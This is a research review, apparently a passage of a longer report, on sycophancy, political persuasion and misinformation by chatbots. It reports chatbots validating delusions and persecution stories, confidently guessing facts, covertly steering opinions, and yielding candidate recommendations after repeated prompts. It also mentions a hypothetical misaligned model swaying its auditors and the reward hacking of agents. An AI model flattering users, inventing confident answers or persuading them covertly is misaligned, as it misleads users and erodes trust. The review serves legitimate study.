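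The study has two main limits. It recorded people's intentions immediately after they read or chatted, so it cannot show whether friendships suffered. It also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic replies making people humbler.

### Three weeks of personal advice

A later project, which shares two researchers with that study, followed people for longer and used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o but had different instructions, so the sycophantic one supported the user's views while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side.

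The researchers first surveyed 228 people, who wanted much more emotional support and validation from friends and family than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. A second group of 391 people then each discussed a personal situation with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot got no higher ratings for information, but it got higher ratings for emotional support and validation, which people normally seek from those close to them.

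That seemed to change how people viewed their next conversation. In a third study of 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. The effect size was a Cohen's d of 0.18, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.2 would place the average person in one group at about the 58th percentile of the other. A difference that small is hard to notice in any one person.

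The main experiment lasted three weeks. It began with 1,400 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and the analysis covers 1,364 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

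People in the sycophantic group came closer than those in the neutral group to preferring the chatbot's advice over advice from friends and family. The gap between the two narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (effect size 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 points, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). The difference seemed to depend on how close the chatbot came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

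Several feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt as well understood by those people and showed no less intellectual humility. They did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, and their emotional well-being was no different. Of the experiment's four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice showed a clear effect. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result especially needs replication.

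In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people blamed the other person in a conflict no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than after one with the neutral chatbot. This does not contradict Cheng's results, because the questions were different, but it strengthens the suspicion that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving replies. A neutral adviser may be a more realistic baseline than a critical one, and the measured harm is smaller when compared with it.

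The effects in Ibrahim's studies were not concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, so they could amount to a diffuse harm if they also occurred among ChatGPT's users at large. The trial can't show that they do, because the researchers chose topics where uncritical support was most likely to do harm, while everyday use includes a lot of programming and homework. But the trial may also have understated the effects, because it lasted only three weeks and its chatbots, unlike many commercial ones, had no memory of earlier conversations.

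### How agreement can lead to delusion

In some reported cases the harm has been far greater. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, some of which have led to lawsuits.

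Case reports cannot establish that sycophancy caused a user's delusions, because people sometimes develop delusions without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence to test whether only careless or vulnerable users would fall for flattery.

The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and begins by thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In reality it is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

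1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
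4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report supporting the false view multiplies her odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and each report supporting the truth divides them by 1.5. If misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12, the odds reach about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something false. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π.

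Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and they occurred in half of all conversations when every reply was (π = 1). The cause is a feedback loop in which the user voices an early doubt, the chatbot supports it, and she becomes more likely to voice it again. The simulated chatbot is not designed to favor falsehoods, and users who happen to lean toward the truth at first grow more confident in it through the same loop.

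Chandra and colleagues found that making the chatbot truthful reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Their truthful version could report only real evidence, but it still chose the piece the user would like best. This lets it report misleading evidence more often than an impartial chatbot, which does so 40% of the time. The sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces is misleading, which happens in 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of rounds. A user who keeps voicing the false view therefore receives mostly misleading evidence, even though all of it is real.

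Another remedy is to warn users. In this version, the user understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates from the conversation how sycophantic this one is. Warned users spiralled much less often, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and users learned to discount it. Some risk also remained when users were warned and the chatbot was truthful. For warned users, a truthful sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

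The model shows that sycophancy can cause delusions in someone who reasons well, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Its numbers are deliberately simple, and the user learns about the question only from the chatbot. A real person also hears from friends, doctors and newspapers, and usually starts out thinking it more likely than not that, say, the universe is real. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the risk. They also suggest that real people can be no more robust than their ideal reasoner. That claim is too strong, because an unwarned user in the model trusts the chatbot completely and many real users don't.

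### How often it happens

Estimating prevalence requires real conversations, and companies hold most of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used other Claude models to classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

The study examined "disempowerment", which the researchers define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Because they seldom knew a user's values or what happened after a chat, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For instance, confirming someone's belief in a government plot against them has severe potential to distort their view of reality, whether or not the person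 believes the reply.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for this kind of distortion. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, Claude declared elaborate stories of persecution "CONFIRMED" or endorsed a user's claim to be a prophet. In others, users asked whether their partner was manipulative, and Claude confidently said yes. Most users actively sought such answers and built on them. The distortion tended to grow as the conversation continued, much as in the Bayesian model.

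Averages across all conversations hide large differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. This fits the prediction that sycophancy is worse where there is no settled answer, though people also bring more delicate problems to those conversations.

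The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example by thanking Claude for opening their eyes and then confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures probably miss many cases, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what happened next. They may also include people who would have reached the same belief alone. The classifiers are also inexact. Their ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

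OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% for emotional attachment. OpenAI cautions that these are initial estimates of rare events that are hard to classify. The figures describe users' condition and don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT.

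The same publication has more direct evidence about the model's behaviour. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released that August. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in real use. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and the clinicians it consulted agreed about which replies were good only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the improvement shows that many of the earlier unsatisfactory replies were avoidable.

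### Comfort and choice

Many people like sycophantic replies. In the last of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return.

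Claude's users show a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Approval was below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users often openly regretted it. A thumbs-up is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation helped, especially when users don't realize they are mistaken.

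Not every reward model favours such replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and used a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average one. Although the mathematics of RLHF allows a reward model to make the problem worse, this one neither worsened nor reduced it.

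Some people also find comfort in being agreed with. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and the researchers argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Other users found the flattery irritating, or tested for it by proposing bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them.

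*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports complaints from the same posts. One user wrote that, during a quarrel with a colleague, ChatGPT called every suspicion justified and praised the user's bravery. The user later realized that the slight had been imaginary and that following the advice would have started a real conflict. Others described friends sinking into delusion. The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, and the stories are unverified, so they illustrate both comfort and harm but do not show which is more common.

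Whether it is patronizing to call sycophancy a harm when adults prefer it depends on what they think they are getting. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair", so at least some of them mistook flattery for an independent opinion. A preference based on that mistake is weak evidence of what is good for them. But the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim's study mostly said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, so they got what they wanted, which was company more than judgment.

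A chatbot can also, to some extent, comfort users without flattering them. It can acknowledge that someone is hurt without saying their sister is to blame. In Cheng's experiments, a warm tone did not by itself change people's judgments. The harm came from approving of what the user had done, so a developer could remove much of it while keeping some of the comfort.

### The models of late 2026

Most of these measurements concern older models. Cheng's tests included GPT-4o, Ibrahim's chatbots ran on a version of it from November 2024, and about 60% of the conversations in Anthropic's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released several newer generations, and comparable rates for models from late 2026 are hard to find.

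Sycophancy was still a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models in October 2026, according to *Why do large language models agree with users* (Sandle, 2026). Current models could still be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o was, since OpenAI began testing for the problem after April 2025 and reported large improvements in mental-health conversations later that year. But companies still have a commercial reason to build sycophantic models, because users reward agreement with high ratings and return visits. The 2025 rates shouldn't be applied to today's models, but the decline in the most blatant flattery doesn't mean the problem is solved.

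## Persuasion spread over many conversations

A slant in the same direction for every user could shift public opinion even if each conversation has little effect, because the small effects add up. Sycophancy draws each user toward what that user already thinks, so its effects on public opinion partly cancel out across a large population.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion. Manipulation usually means influence that gets around a person's judgment, for example by deceiving them or hiding who benefits. A shop assistant who explains why one kettle is better is persuading the customer, but concealing a commission on the sale would make it manipulation. A biased model is harder to classify because all its facts may be true and nobody may have meant to mislead, yet the user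 takes a lopsided selection of facts for a neutral one.

### Where the influence comes from

When an operator, the company or person running a chatbot, orders the influence, it is misuse rather than misalignment. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses one such case on an online forum, where 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months and tailored their arguments to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics.

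Training can also give a model a bias that nobody asked for. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 models vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sixteen of them chose Biden every time. The study also tested three base models, which had only been pretrained. Two of them chose Biden less often than their finished versions did, so turning a model into an assistant seems to have strengthened the lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) complicates this picture. It compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that models which looked moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions, liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

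An absorbed bias is misalignment if the developer wanted balanced answers or if the bias works against users' interest in getting them. This can be hard to judge because, as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, political neutrality has no settled definition. A model is not misaligned just because it reports a fact that helps one party.

The remaining possibility is that a model persuades people in order to advance an aim of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. Neither that study nor any other described here found a case of this. The evidence is strong that operators can instruct models to influence people, and fairly strong that models absorb political leanings. Whether those leanings change users' minds is disputed, and persuasion in pursuit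 of a model's own aims remains hypothetical.

### Models told to persuade

In the largest experiments, researchers explicitly told models to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for nine minutes on average with a model arguing for one side, and rated it again. A typical version of the set-up moved average agreement by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved it by almost 12. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

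They also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Selecting, at each turn, the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

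The small gain from tailoring is surprising, given the concern about personalized propaganda. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered most, but the claims became less reliable as they multiplied. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining every advantage would shift opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, since telling one model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

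The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were similar in size but differed in their post-training. OpenAI was probably not aiming for persuasiveness, in which case a routine update unintentionally made the model better at influencing people.

Effects are smaller where people have firm opinions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. The effect was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize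 psychedelic drugs. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

In experiments from 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' advantage came largely from writing more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI had beaten them.

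Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Changes in attitude came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A measured shift in opinion is therefore a poor guide to how many people will act differently, including how many will vote differently.

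All these experiments show what a model can do when it is told to persuade paid participants who stay for the conversation. In Lin's experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The experiments don't show how often a model pushes a view without instructions. The mechanism could still carry over to ordinary use, since a model that answers a factual question with a one-sided choice of facts is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

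### Influence that users did not ask for

Two experiments tested whether models shift voters' views without being told to persuade, with conflicting results. Potter and colleagues asked registered voters to discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with one of three models over five exchanges. Afterwards, Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In a preregistered experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 points toward its measured position on average, but the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they detected no effect and could rule out any as large as the minimum they had said in advance would matter.

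The null result is stronger evidence about absorbed bias, because Aldahoul and colleagues compared the same models with and without an instruction to argue. Potter's main figure compares people before and after a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know which feature of the models caused the change. But the experiments don't directly contradict each other, since one was about candidates and the other about policies, and a model may lean more consistently on the choice between two politicians than on an issue such as housing.

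Effects are clearer when researchers build the slant themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest text favouring one answer, and this changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a larger follow-up, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Those who saw biased suggestions, including people who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little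 to reduce the shift.

Noticing a slant may not protect people from being influenced by it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city budget after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant. Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant increased the share for veterans by 5.5 percentage points and cut education by 5.7. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Of the people with a slanted assistant, 54% recognized the bias, but they seemed to be influenced as much as the others. The study was too small to settle the question, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, concluded that models are less persuasive when people perceive them as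 biased.

The most detailed evidence on how concealment works comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that merely listed them first did little better. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter of participants reported any bias. When they also told it to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Hiding the intent removed about half of the promotional effect, though people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search engine.

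In all the experiments with a built-in slant, the researchers acted as the operator and made the bias strong. The experiments show that users can absorb a bias without realizing it, but a bias that a model picks up by accident is probably weaker. Aldahoul's null result suggests that such a bias may often be too weak to matter in a single conversation.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on everyday influence. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally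 into the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion by an estimated 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

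Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make its argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. A covert argument was typically 54 words inside a conversation about something else, while the open conversation contained 212 words about the policy.

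Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also lose more users.

These results support an old objection to fears about propaganda, that persuasion outside the laboratory is usually weak. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and Velez and colleagues describe their covert effect as comparable to that of campaign advertisements. Most people rarely think about politics, and those who raise it with a chatbot tend to have firm views already. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US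 midterm elections. Only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

The same pool of participants shifted a great deal after one open conversation, so the objection does not show that people cannot be persuaded. If more voters begin asking chatbots whom to vote for, the laboratory results will become a better guide. The experiment may have understated what a determined operator could do, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed opinions and paid participants to chat often, and both choices should have made persuasion easier.

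Unlike Velez's covert instruction to steer a conversation toward one policy, an absorbed bias could slant the answer whenever a user raised any political subject. About 5.75% of the Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Users might also find an absorbed bias harder to notice, since nothing in the answer would seem out of place. But a bias that broad would appear across many topics, which Velez and colleagues expect would make it easier for outside auditors to find.

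### A one-point shift in a close election

Suppose 7 million people vote in an election, and a biased model makes 1% of them, or 70,000 people, switch from candidate B to candidate A. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so the margin shifts toward A by 140,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. If B would otherwise have won by less than that, A wins instead.

This assumes that the model reaches everyone, that its influence lasts and that nothing pushes back. More generally, the change in A's lead is

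2 × N × e × d × r × (1 − c)

where N is the number of voters, e is the share who discuss the election with the model, d is the share of those people who switch, r is the fraction of the effect that lasts until election day, and c is the fraction that opposing influences undo.

| | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who discuss the election with the model (e) | 10% | 50% |
| Share of them who switch (d) | 1% | 1% |
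| Effect remaining on election day (r) | 40% | 100% |
| Effect undone by opposing influences (c) | 50% | 0% |
| Voters who switch in the end | 1,400 | 35,000 |
| Change in A's lead | 2,800 votes (0.04 points) | 70,000 votes (1 point) |

A one-point effect on the people the model reaches changes 25 times as many votes in the strong case as in the weak one. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote both writing-assistant studies, told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The strong case easily exceeds that figure. To reach it in the weak case, the model would have to change the votes of about 14 in every 100 people who discussed the election with it, far more than experiments with unprompted models support.

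Some features of an absorbed bias would bring a real election closer to the strong case. Regular users would meet the bias again in each new conversation, so the fading of its effect would matter less than it does after a single chat. Rival campaigns can't answer a slant they don't know about the way they would answer an advertisement. Switching to another chatbot might not help, because all 18 models in Potter's simulation leaned the same way.

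The size of the effect is much less certain. Most of the experiments measured movement on a 0–100 rating scale, and a one-point move on that scale doesn't mean that one person in a hundred changes their vote. Most people who feel slightly warmer toward a candidate were already going to vote for that candidate or are still a long way from doing so. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect of covert persuasion grew over eight weeks. On this evidence, an absorbed bias could decide a nearly tied election but is unlikely to overturn a lead of several points.

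## Small errors repeated across many users

A model can mislead people without favoring any side. It may give the wrong deadline for registering to vote, or report that a program works when it doesn't. Such errors can do great harm in total even if they are rare, but only some of them hurt anyone.

### From errors to harm

Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one factual question a week, and 1% of the answers are wrong. That is 10 million wrong answers a week, yet someone who tested the chatbot with 50 questions would have a 60% chance of seeing no errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, users would still get a million wrong answers a week, and even a test of 1,000 questions would turn up no errors more than a third of the time.

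A wrong answer does harm only if several other things happen. For example, if a chatbot overstates the safe dose of a painkiller, the user must still notice the figure, believe it over the label on the packet and take that much, and the dose must be high enough to injure them. Some users escape harm at each step. Others would have taken too much anyway, so the answer made no difference to them. Errors therefore usually far outnumber the people harmed, although one error in a widely used program or document can harm many people.

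Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Users notice broken code when they try to run it, but a wrong deadline can go unnoticed until the real one has passed.

### Answers about voting

Voting rules make a good test because election offices publish the correct answers. They are also harder to get right than many other facts because they vary by American state and change from one election to the next.

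Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven chatbots before the November midterms. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters really ask. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained false or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The 13.9% figure doesn't measure a typical voter's risk, because some of the chatbots have far more users than others, and ChatGPT, the most widely used in America, did better than average.

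The public radio network NPR covered these results and ran its own test, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim to be in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to both the liberal voter and the conservative one.

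OpenAI replied that NPR's experiment set out to provoke a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that the seven-chatbot study had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's responses there with those on the website and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

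Two other tests used different questions and stricter or looser definitions of an error. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

| Test | Date | Wrong or outdated answers |
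|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% for both |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% |

The table doesn't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes over elections, where old information is most likely to mislead. They also asked each question only once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time.

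States United's finding of zero errors calls for similar caution. In at least 79 of the 402 second-round responses, Google returned only a list of links, so there was no answer that could be wrong. Even with no errors in the other 323 or so, the true error rate could be almost 1%. The finding also excludes omissions. ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and States United counted these as incomplete. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, another 16% of English answers were correct but unclear or missing something a voter might need.

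Even the narrower figure of 5.9% doesn't measure how many people lost their vote. Suppose 10 million people each ask one question about how to vote, and 590,000 get a misleading answer. If half of them believe it, a fifth of the believers act on it before someone corrects them, and a tenth of those can't fix the mistake in time, 5,900 people lose their vote. Halving each of the three fractions reduces that to about 740. None of these tests measured those fractions, which affect the total far more than the difference between a 12% and a 14% error rate.

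### News and search

Reported error rates for news are higher. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Almost 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. By a broader standard that also covered bias and choice of sources, 90% fell short.

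Counting an answer as wrong if it contains any error penalizes long answers. If an answer contains 20 factual claims and each is 98% likely to be right, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. The error may also be minor. The share of answers with an error is therefore a poor measure of how often people are misinformed on the point they asked about.

Some of the errors are serious, though. The British think tank Demos found misinformation in the answers to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*. The AI services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and falsely claimed that voters needed identification at polling stations. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier,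 according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

AI search tools often cite sources that don't support their answers. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times that found this problem in 37% to 56% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, depending on the model. Unsupported answers can still be true, so this range isn't a rate of false answers. But errors are harder to catch when the cited page doesn't contain the claim, and 60% of American adults read such summaries.

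### Honest mistakes and confident guesses

Many of these errors are not misalignment. A chatbot that repeats last year's deadline because an election office left it on its website has made an honest mistake. The error is misalignment if the model has no good evidence for any date but states one confidently because training rewarded it for doing so.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing often reward guessing. Most tests of language models are scored like an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer should still guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. If wrong answers lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only for a student who was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the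 leading tests to change their scoring, because adding tests for false statements would do little while the main tests still favoured guessing.

Human raters can push models the same way. They often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a reward model can learn to score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know", according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The result is misaligned because a user deciding how to vote or what medicine to take needs to know when the answer is a guess.

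Better incentives wouldn't remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will make false statements on some inputs. But it also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a model can make this estimate and still answers with full confidence, the developer could have trained it to express doubt.

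A voter can't tell an honest mistake from a confident guess, because both produce the same wrong date. The voting and news tests count them together, so their error rates overstate the part due to misalignment. Training a model to decline whenever it is unsure would prevent some wrong answers but leave more users without help. In the seven-chatbot study, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

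### Shortcuts in delegated work

Misalignment is easier to identify when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs and editing files. Agents sometimes cheat by passing a check without doing the job, which is called reward hacking.

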